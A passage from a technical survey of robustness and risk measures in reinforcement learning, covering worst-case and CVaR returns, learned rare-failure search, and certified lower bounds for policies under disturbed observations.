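*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) standardises the kinds of disturbance instead. Its suite has over 60 tasks, and a tester can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. In one adversarial test, a large language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and supplied a false state to the policy. This lowered a walking robot's returns more than random noise did. However, the suite usually measures performance in the environment where the policy is deployed, so a tester who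 wants a worst-case return has to choose a set of disturbances and take the minimum return across them.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) builds on that suite's interface. It compares 14 robust training methods with six standard ones under 220 disturbances, using five training runs per method and 20 episodes per disturbance. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. For each task, two fixed reference returns define 0 and 100 on the scale. The scores are averages over many disturbances, so a policy that fails completely under one of them can still score well.

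The study also shows that the choice of parameters matters. In a hopping task, delays between the policy's decision and the robot's movement lowered the score by about two-thirds, which a test that varied only mass and friction would not have revealed. When several disturbances acted together, the strongest methods fell below half of their nominal scores, a larger drop than under any single disturbance. In a separate test, a robot policy that works from camera images kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur.

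Some recent papers include the whole curve of return against a parameter. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, vary torso mass and friction for the hopping robot, separately and together. They train five policies, run 20 episodes for each and plot the results with 95 per cent confidence bands. Such a curve shows where the return is lowest, how wide the region of low return is and whether the return is still falling at the edge of the tested range.

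## Rare disasters within a single environment

Each worst-case return described so far is the lowest of a set of average returns. The adversary chooses the environment, but the return in that environment is still an average over good and bad runs. A policy that occasionally ends in disaster can therefore have a high worst-case return.

### A disaster in one run out of a hundred

Suppose a policy returns 100 on 99 per cent of runs and −1,000 on the other 1 per cent. Its expected return is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89. If the disaster rate could be anything from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the worst-case return is the expected return at 2 per cent, which is 78. A second policy that returns 78 on every run has the same worst-case return but never has a disaster.

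At the 1 per cent rate, four measures give very different pictures of the first policy.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected return | 89 |
| 5 per cent quantile | 100 |
| 5 per cent CVaR | −120 |
| Worst outcome | −1,000 |

The 5 per cent quantile is the lowest return x such that at least 5 per cent of runs return x or less. Only 1 per cent of runs end in disaster, so the quantile is 100. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of runs. One-fifth of those runs return −1,000 and the rest return 100, so CVaR is −120.

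A tester who makes 200 runs has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of seeing no disaster. In that case, all four measures equal 100 and the standard error is zero, so the usual margin for sampling error gives no protection. With 30 episodes per setting, as in the grid tests, the chance of seeing no disaster at a given setting is 74 per cent.

Some methods penalise the variance of the return instead. García and Fernández object that variance treats unusually high and unusually low returns alike. A policy that returns 78 on 99 per cent of runs and 1,178 on the rest has the same mean and variance as the first policy, but its rare outcome is much better than its usual one.

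### Methods aimed at the worst outcome

If analysts know which transitions are possible, they can calculate the worst outcome by working backwards from the last step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion for a fixed policy π and a run of limited length:

V_h(s) = r(s, π(s)) + min V_{h+1}(s′).

Here V_h(s) is the lowest total reward the policy can collect from step h onwards, starting in state s. The minimum covers every next state s′ with a non-zero probability, and the value after the last step is 0.

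Because this measure ignores how likely each outcome is, its results can be perverse. The machine running at full speed may break down after its first step, so its worst outcome is 1, while the slow machine's is 0.75. The measure therefore ranks the fast policy higher, even though that policy breaks down more often and has a lower worst-case return (10.26 against 12.61).

Heger developed a method called Q̂-learning that needs no model. It keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the worst return that can follow action a in state s, and updates it after every step:

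Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ).

The method takes the maximum over the next actions a′ because it is meant to find a good policy. To evaluate a deterministic policy, a tester would replace the maximum with the value of the action the policy takes. *SQT* (2024) presents the original version for costs, in which the minimum and maximum are swapped.

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new sample, so good and bad luck average out. A Q̂ estimate, by contrast, can only fall. If it starts high, the first ordinary run in the example brings it down to 100 and the first disaster brings it down to −1,000, where it stays. Until that disaster happens, the estimate is far too high. A single faulty reward reading of −5,000 would also lower the estimate permanently.

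García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tried Q̂-learning in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff but doesn't always move in the direction it chooses. When the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and there is no discounting. If every route to the goal could end in a fall, the worst-case return for walking is below −100, so jumping at once is better by this criterion, even if a route reaches the goal 99 times in 100. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

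Gaskett proposed an intermediate update, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which moves its estimate towards

r + γ[ (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ].

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. The minimum covers the agent's own next actions, not chance outcomes, as if an adversary chose the action with probability β at each step. If the best next action has a value of 10 and the worst has a value of −50, the bracketed term equals 4 at β = 0.1 and −20 at β = 0.5.

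In Gaskett's tests, the method at β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, though the agent sometimes reached the goal. The pessimism isn't surprising, since at that setting the agent has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through ten steps without the adversary taking over.

Heger also suggested ignoring returns that are rarer than a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 5 per cent excludes the disaster and gives a worst-case return of 100, while a threshold of 0.5 per cent keeps it and gives −1,000. The threshold prevents one-in-a-million events from determining the result, but it also excludes disasters that are only slightly rarer than the threshold, however severe they are.

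### Quantiles and CVaR

Heger's threshold rule is close to a quantile, which finance calls value at risk. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) explains that the quantile at level α guarantees a return at least that high with probability 1 − α. The quantile doesn't limit the losses in the remaining runs. CVaR averages those losses, so it depends on their size.

| Level α | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
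| 20% | 100 | 45 |
| 10% | 100 | −10 |
| 5% | 100 | −120 |
| 2% | 100 | −450 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the disaster gave a return of −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the 5 per cent quantile would still be 100, but the 5 per cent CVaR would fall to −199,920. CVaR approaches the expected return as α rises to 100 per cent, and the worst possible return as α falls to zero.

A quantile can also fail to reflect a risk that builds up over several runs. In six independent runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 5.9 per cent. The 5 per cent quantile of the six-run total is therefore −500, even though each run has a 5 per cent quantile of 100. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that CVaR, unlike the quantile, is a coherent risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that the measured risk of a combination never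 exceed the sum of the separate risks. The CVaR of the six-run total is about −533, which is better than −720, six times the single-run CVaR of −120.

CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because most runs contribute nothing to it. With 200 runs, the estimate of the 5 per cent CVaR is the average of the worst ten returns. Each disaster among them lowers the estimate by 110, so two disasters give the correct value of −120. But the sample has a 13 per cent chance of containing no disasters, which gives an estimate of 100, and a 14 per cent chance of containing four or more, which gives −340 or less.

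### Bad luck as a change of probabilities

CVaR is also a worst-case expectation. Let p(x) be the true probability of each return x. An adversary may replace it with any q(x) that satisfies

0 ≤ q(x) ≤ p(x)/α and Σ q(x) = 1.

The lowest expected return the adversary can reach is the CVaR at level α. When α is 5 per cent, the adversary can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. It can therefore raise the disaster's probability from 1 to 20 per cent, which lowers the expected return to 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 100 = −120, the same as the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs.

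A measure of risk due to chance in one known environment can therefore equal the worst-case return over a set of imagined environments. The larger disaster rate of 20 per cent gives bad runs more weight, and nobody has to believe that the true rate might be that high.

A Kullback–Leibler ball limits the total divergence of the adversary's probabilities from the true ones, instead of capping how much more likely the adversary can make each outcome.

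| Radius δ | Highest disaster probability | Lowest expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 89 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 | 36% | −293 |
| log 20 ≈ 3.0 | 77% | −744 |
| log 100 ≈ 4.6 or more | 100% | −1,000 |

At log 100 the adversary can make the disaster certain, and the expected return equals the worst outcome, as on the icy path at a radius of about 3.9. For models with many steps, Wang and colleagues prove the result one transition at a time. At a radius of log(1/p_min), where p_min is again the smallest non-zero transition probability, the average in the worst-case Bellman equation drops out:

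min Σ q(s′)v(s′) = min v(s′).

The second minimum is over the next states that are possible in the nominal model. When the minimizing state occurs at every step and the policy is deterministic, the worst environment produces a single sequence of states, the worst path. The return of this path is the policy's worst outcome.

The entropic risk measure moves between the mean and the worst outcome without an explicit set. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a return R as

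ERM_β = −(1/β) log E[ e^(−βR) ].

A higher β gives disasters more weight. In the example, the measure falls from 80 at β = 0.001 to −147 at 0.005, −540 at 0.01 and −954 at 0.1. The right β depends on the units of reward, so a value that suits one task may be far too cautious for another.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces β with a level α, as CVaR does:

EVaR_α = max over β > 0 of { ERM_β + (1/β) log α }.

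With λ = 1/β and δ = log(1/α), this is the same as the dual formula for Kullback–Leibler balls. The 5 per cent EVaR is therefore the lowest expected return in a ball of radius log 20, which is −744 in the table. The 5 per cent CVaR is only −120. EVaR and CVaR can thus differ greatly at the same level when disasters are rare and severe, although Su and colleagues describe EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR.

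### Luck over many steps

In a run with many steps, an analyst can apply CVaR to the total return or separately at each step. Du and colleagues study the per-step version, iterated CVaR, which replaces the minimum in the worst-path recursion with the CVaR of the next state's value.

Suppose a run has three steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault that reduces the return by 100. The expected return is −15. The two versions of CVaR at the 5 per cent level are as follows.

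- For the total return, the worst 5 per cent of runs contain about 1.15 faults on average, so the CVaR is about −115.
- For the step-by-step version, the worst 5 per cent of results at each step are all faults. The iterated CVaR is −300, which is the return of a run with three faults. That happens once in 8,000 runs.

Step-by-step CVaR makes the adversary much stronger than CVaR of the total return does, because the adversary can raise the probability of bad outcomes again at every step. With α = 5 per cent, it can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely at each step, so a three-step path can become up to 8,000 times as likely. With CVaR of the total return, a path can become at most 20 times as likely over the whole run.

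Du and colleagues recommend the step-by-step version where catastrophic states are unacceptable, as in clinical treatment or helicopter control. They recommend CVaR of the total return where a bad result is costly but not fatal, as in finance. Su considers the step-by-step version hard to interpret and inaccurate as a substitute for CVaR of the total return. The total-return version has an advantage for reporting on a given policy because its level refers to a known share of complete runs.

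The step-by-step version is appealing largely because ordinary dynamic programming can optimise it. That matters less when the policy is fixed, since a tester can sort the returns from many runs and average the worst 5 per cent. If the model is known, distributional dynamic programming can keep a distribution of returns for each state instead of a single average, so an analyst can read both the quantile and the CVaR from it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues extend such methods to finding policies that optimise measures of this kind in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.

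### Searching for rare failures

All of these measures depend on seeing the disaster or knowing that it is possible. The calculation that gave 299 random environments also applies to runs, so a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million such runs.

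*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) illustrates the problem using the example of a self-driving car whose maker decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. If the car crashes more than once per 100 million miles, its expected return is negative, but a long test drive could easily end without a crash.

Their study is an early example of learned failure search. They trained a neural network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition, then tested the agent where the predicted risk was high. They used two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of a race track and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, the starting condition is a standing pose and a failure is a fall.

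Such a predictor needs examples of failure, and the finished agents rarely failed. The median humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from training, when earlier, weaker versions of the agent failed more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could account for differences between versions.

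The search then worked as follows.

1. Draw many starting conditions at random, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Use the network to predict the failure probability for each, which is much cheaper than running the agent.
3. Run the agent from the condition with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

The researchers tested five agents on each task and compared the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure.

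| Task | Learned search: median (range) | Random testing: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |

For the median humanoid agent, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one humanoid agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but could still fail from others.

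A failure every five episodes of search doesn't mean that the agent fails in 20 per cent of ordinary episodes, because the search picks difficult conditions. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. The tester runs difficult conditions more often than they would normally occur and gives each failure a weight to compensate:

weight = (ordinary probability of the condition) / (probability of choosing it in the test).

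The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose 1 per cent of starting poses are hard, and the agent falls from 10 per cent of those and never from the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the tester uses hard poses in half of 1,000 runs, about 50 runs end in falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect one fall and have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

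The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is wrong, provided that the test can select every condition from which the agent might fail. A good predictor only makes the estimate less noisy. Uesato and colleagues show that the noise is smallest when each condition's normal sampling probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to the square root of its failure probability. If one pose is 100 times as likely as another to cause a fall, its factor is ten times as large. Only the relative predictions matter, so a predictor that doubles every probability works equally well.

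They also measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. Estimating a rate takes far more episodes than finding one failure because the tester has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

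Better estimates also help an operator choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version selected with the learned method was more than three times as reliable as the one selected with random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so an operator could not safely default to the final version.

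The approach relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor may rate the relevant conditions as safe, and the test will then rarely select them. In the numerical example, a fall from a supposedly easy pose has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 falls from hard poses. One such fall would nearly triple the estimated rate. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single test will often miss these falls and give a rate that is too low.

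Uesato and colleagues give two reasons why this may be less serious in practice. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, and their humanoid predictor predicted higher risks for poses unlike any in its data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the learned method and using the random tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing that random testing alone would need.

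The resulting failure rate applies to one environment and one distribution of starting conditions. If the humanoid's mass were uncertain, a tester would have to repeat the estimate at different masses to look for the highest failure rate. Testing ten masses at 15,000 episodes each would take 150,000 episodes, still fewer than random testing needed for a single mass.

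## Proving a lower bound when observations are disturbed

A policy can also perform badly when a dirty lens, a faulty sensor or an attacker changes its observations without changing the environment. At step t the true state is sₜ, but the policy receives sₜ + δₜ and chooses its action from that. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state and the chosen action. The uncertainty set is now a set of disturbances, and the worst-case return is the policy's lowest expected return over that set.

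Some researchers limit the disturbance at each step, so that the size of every δₜ is at most ε. Others limit the total over a run:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ ε.

A disturbance of size 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a total size of 1, measured by the ℓ2 norm. An adversary limited to that total could instead apply a disturbance of size 1 at a single step, such as when a ball reaches the player's paddle.

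An attack on the policy searches for harmful disturbances and, like any search, gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A certified lower bound holds for every disturbance in the set, including those that existing attacks miss. Researchers turned to certificates partly because new attacks kept defeating policies that had withstood older ones.

### Passing intervals through the network

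Many policies use a neural network to estimate the return from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, a method for such policies. CARRL finds a lower bound on each action's estimate over all the states that could have produced the observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

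Suppose a robot measures its distance from an obstacle as x = 1, but the true distance could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2 − x). Its estimate for driving on is 10h₁ + 5h₂, and its estimate for stopping is always 13. Each unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so the estimate for driving on is at least 8 + 4 = 12. This lower bound is less than 13, so the robot stops.

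That bound is too low because the first unit is lowest at x = 0.8 and the second at x = 1.2, and no single distance gives both values. The true minimum is 14, at x = 0.8. Dropping the links between states in a robust MDP makes its bound too low for the same reason. CARRL reduces this error by using linear bounds that depend on x. Here they give the true minimum of 14, so the robot drives on. They are less exact when a unit switches between zero and a positive value within the range, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

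In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) demonstrated an extended version of CARRL on pedestrian avoidance, a classic control task and the Atari game Pong. Later researchers still describe CARRL as suitable only for tasks with few observed quantities. A more basic limitation is that it bounds the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself. If the network wrongly estimates a return of 14 for driving into a wall, the bound is wrong too.

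### Following every action that could change

To bound the actual reward, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) first works out which actions a disturbance could change. It smooths the network's estimates by averaging them over many copies of the observation, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. These averages change only gradually as the observation changes, so a small disturbance can't change the chosen action if its average is well above the others.

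Let q₁ and q₂ be the smoothed estimates for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible estimate and 1 the highest. The chosen action stays the same for any disturbance smaller than

r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ].

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius r is about 0.029. Increasing σ can raise or lower r. For example, if doubling σ moved q₁ and q₂ closer together, to 0.72 and 0.65, r would fall to about 0.020.

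If r exceeds the permitted disturbance at every state in a run, the adversary can't change any action. Otherwise, the search branches at each state where the action could change and follows every possible action to the end of the run. The lowest total reward among these runs is the certified bound.

The number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions available at each step, there are 1,024 runs of ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ runs of 200 steps. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps in two Atari games but only ten in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns a point at every step. When rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a run as soon as its total reward reaches the lowest total found so far.

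The bound applies to one starting state and requires a deterministic environment. It is also subject to statistical error because the smoothed estimates come from samples. If the calculation has a 95 per cent chance of being right at each of ten states where the adversary could act, the whole bound holds with only about 60 per cent confidence (0.95¹⁰).

Wu and colleagues applied their certificates to policies from nine training methods. Some of the bounds equalled the return under a tested attack over a wide range of disturbance sizes. Where the two are equal, they are the exact worst case for that starting state, apart from statistical error. Other policies had the same return under attack but very different certified bounds, so the attack alone could not show which had the stronger guarantee. In Pong, the search gave bounds above zero only for small disturbances.

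### Smoothing a whole episode

A policy can still earn a high return when disturbed observations change several of its actions. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is moving away. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore bounds the return of the whole episode without checking each action. The smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation and then acts as usual.

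Suppose that, without any disturbance, the smoothed policy earns at least t with probability p. Under any disturbance with a total size of at most ε, it earns at least t with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ) or more.

The argument is easiest to follow for a disturbance that the adversary fixes in advance.

1. Without the disturbance, the noise has its centre at zero. The disturbance moves the centre by a distance of at most ε.
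2. The environment and the policy decide which noise values lead to a return of at least t. The proof assumes only that these values have a total probability of p.
3. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the set of noise values that loses the most probability when the centre moves. It consists of all values whose component in the direction of the move is below some threshold c.
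4. That component has a standard deviation of σ, so Φ(c/σ) = p and c = σΦ⁻¹(p).
5. After the move, the component has a mean of ε. The probability that it stays below c is Φ((c − ε)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

A real adversary can react during the episode. The policy's early actions reveal something about the noise it received, and the adversary can use this when choosing later disturbances. The combined noise and disturbance then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. Wu and colleagues also smoothed whole runs, but their proof doesn't cover adversaries that react this way.

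Kumar and colleagues close the gap by first showing that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random. They then work backwards through the episode, repeatedly merging the last two disturbances into one without changing the worst-case probability, until the whole budget falls on the first observation and the simple argument applies. This proves that no adaptive attack can do more damage than the formula allows, though the first step may not be the best time to attack in a real task.

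The formula is also tight, because the adversary reaches the limit in a one-step game where the policy earns t exactly when the noisy observation is below the threshold. Proving a higher bound would require more information about the task than p, ε and σ.

### A worked example

Suppose a smoothed policy has a 0.95 probability of balancing the pole for all 200 steps, which earns a return of 200. If ε/σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) − 0.5 = 1.645 − 0.5 = 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is about 0.874. Because returns in this task are never negative, the expected return is at least 0.874 × 200, or about 175.

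| ε/σ | Probability of earning 200, at least | Expected return, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 175 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.361 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 18 |

Wu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the average return that uses only the range of possible returns. At ε/σ = 0.5, it subtracts about 80 from the undisturbed average and gives 110. They describe this bound as too loose for practical use.

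Using more thresholds can raise the lower bound of 175 on expected return. If the policy also earns at least 100 with probability 0.99, the formula guarantees that return with probability 0.966 under the disturbance. The expected return is then at least 100 × 0.966 + 100 × 0.874 = 184. The bound rises because the first 100 points are guaranteed with a higher probability than the second 100.

In practice the tester doesn't know p exactly, so they run the smoothed policy without disturbances, count how often it earns at least t, and put a lower confidence limit for p into the formula. If 9,500 of 10,000 episodes succeed, the 95 per cent lower limit is about 0.946 and the bound falls from 175 to 173. If 95 of 100 episodes succeed, the limit is about 0.898 and the bound falls to 156. With 95 per cent confidence, the bound then holds for all permitted disturbances at once, and the tester doesn't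 have to run any attacks.

### Results and limits of policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certified smoothed policies in four tasks, using 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed policy's certified bound was higher than the average return of an ordinary policy under a tested attack, so the smoothed policy was provably better protected in those tests. When the researchers attacked the smoothed policy, its return was well above the certified bound. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed policies are hard to attack because the adversary can't predict the noise.

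The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The proof allows for an environment in which one disturbance affects every later reward, but a disturbance in Pong mostly affects the current point. Disturbing each of 25 points by 0.5σ requires a total budget of 0.5σ × √25 = 2.5σ. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is only 0.20, compared with 0.874 for a single point.

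A disturbance that a person would hardly notice can also have a large size ε. Kumar and colleagues' Atari policies take images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, dimming every pixel by 0.01 is a disturbance of size 0.84 in one image and 8.4 over 100 images. With σ = 0.1, ε/σ is 84 over the 100 images, so the certificate guarantees essentially nothing.

More noise makes ε/σ smaller but also makes the policy's task harder. In the CartPole example, if doubling σ lowers p from 0.95 to 0.90, the bound at the same ε falls from 175 to 170. The best amount of noise varies widely between tasks. Wu and colleagues found that policies for the game Freeway could tolerate a σ as high as 1, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most policies for Pong.

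The guarantee covers only the policy with the noise, as Chen and colleagues point out. It no longer applies if an operator certifies the smoothed policy and then switches off the noise. The bound also assumes that the real environment matches the one where the tester ran the episodes, so uncertainty about slip rates or friction needs a separate uncertainty set.

### Convex relaxation

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the average return directly, without dividing it into thresholds. Let p now stand for the probability distribution over complete runs of the smoothed policy without a disturbance, and q for the distribution with one. The set of all q that an adversary can produce has an awkward shape. Mu and colleagues replace it with a larger set that is easier to search:

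D_f(q, p) ≤ κ.

D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation distance. The radius κ must be large enough that the new set contains every q a permitted disturbance can produce. The minimum over any such enlarged set is a lower bound on the worst-case return.

As with Kullback–Leibler balls in a finite MDP, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions, here with a search over two numbers:

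max over ν > 0 and η of { ν [ η − κ − E f*( η − J/ν ) ] }.

J is the return of an undisturbed run, E is the average over such runs, and f*(x) is the maximum of xy − f(y) over y > 0, where f is the function that defines the divergence. Any choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound if the average is exact. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the average from 10,000 new episodes and subtract a margin for 99 per cent confidence.

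The choice of divergence affects the bound. In the CartPole example with ε/σ = 0.5, the total variation distance between the disturbed and undisturbed noise is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.197. An adversary who could move that much probability from successful runs to runs that earn nothing would lower the average return from 190 to about 151. The resulting lower bound of 151 is valid but well below 175.

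For disturbances limited in L2 size, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence. For λ ≥ 1, this is the largest amount by which any event's probability under q exceeds λ times its probability under p. In the example, it is about 0.026 at λ = 2. The probability of failure is 0.05 without the disturbance, so it is at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.026 = 0.126 with the disturbance. The probability of success is therefore at least 0.874, which again gives a lower bound of 175.

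Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is at least as high as the threshold bound. They obtained higher bounds in CartPole and especially Freeway as the budget grew, though the advantage shrank with more noise. But with exact probabilities and a threshold at every possible return, the threshold bound is the best that the distribution of returns allows, because a single environment can reach the limit for all thresholds at once. The improvement must therefore come from the limited number of thresholds and the margins for sampling error.

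A clearer advantage of ReCePS is that it also handles disturbances limited by the sum of the absolute changes to the observations (the L1 norm) or by the number of actions that an adversary changes. For changed actions, the smoothed policy takes an action other than its preferred one with a fixed probability, and this randomness serves as the noise.

Mu and colleagues derive κ for disturbed observations by placing the whole disturbance on the first observation. For L1 and L2 budgets, Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this step even against an adversary who reacts during the episode, because the theorem limits how much the probability of any event can change.

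### Certified bounds after risk-averse training

Like an ordinary average, a certified average can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends ReCePS to the entropic risk measure, which gives bad runs more weight. The paper reverses the sign of β, so a more negative β means more risk aversion.

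In their September 2026 study, Li and colleagues also tested whether risk-averse training raises the certified bound. They trained policies with different values of β and certified each policy for the average return and for three risk-averse measures. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, the three measures used β = −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the disturbance budgets ranged from 0 to 1 in both the L1 and L2 norms.

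Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the average return, and the difference was greatest at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, though, the bound on the average rose as training became more risk-averse, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bound also rose and then fell in CartPole and a machine-replacement problem.

The machine-replacement problem suggests why. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2, or 5 if wear has reached 9, and makes the machine like new. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8 but the sensor shows 6. A policy with a threshold of 7 wrongly leaves the machine running, while one with a threshold of 5 still repairs it. If the threshold is too low, however, the policy makes many unnecessary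 repairs.

At large budgets, the bounds can reflect little except the policy's very worst runs. In Lunar Lander, for example, a budget of 1 makes ε/σ equal to 20. Even if the policy reaches a given return in 99.99 per cent of undisturbed runs, the smoothing formula then gives a lower bound of practically zero on the probability of reaching it when observations are disturbed.

Each curve in the study describes a single trained policy, so chance may explain part of the drop between −0.7 and −0.8. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise and fall, because three tasks show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues also rescaled the rewards in all three tasks, so the best value of β won't carry over directly to other tasks.

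## Worst-case value without trusted probabilities

The icy path's slip rate could be anything from 1 to 6 per cent, and the worst-case return did not depend on how likely each rate was. Calculating an expected return requires those probabilities. Treating every rate in the range as equally likely gives an average slip rate of 3.5 per cent and an expected return of 6.5, higher than the road's 6, but the 6.5 has no basis if the designer has no reason to think the rates are equally likely. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which no probabilities can reasonably be assigned.

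The usual measure of value under Knightian uncertainty is the lower expectation. For an uncertain reward X and a set M of probability distributions, it is

E_low(X) = min E_P[X], taken over all P in M.

Worst-case return is a special case in which X is the return and each environment in the uncertainty set gives one distribution over the policy's complete runs.

### Two arguments for the lower expectation

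*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with bets on two urns. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability can explain these preferences, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 per cent likely in urn B.

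Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one prior, a probability distribution held before any evidence arrives. People instead consider a set of priors and, because they dislike uncertainty, value each bet at its lowest expected utility in that set. If the share of red balls in urn B could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and utility equals dollars, each bet on urn B is worth $30, compared with $50 for each bet on urn A.

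Their theorem derives this rule from five conditions on a person's preferences. Three are standard, and the other two allow for hedging:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good. Half a bet on red and half a bet on black in urn B pays $50 whatever the colour, so it is worth more than either $30 bet.

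A person meets all five conditions exactly when there is a closed, convex set of priors such that the person always picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility over that set. The set is inferred from the person's choices and may not contain the true distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that if the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their conditions lead to Wald's minimax rule.

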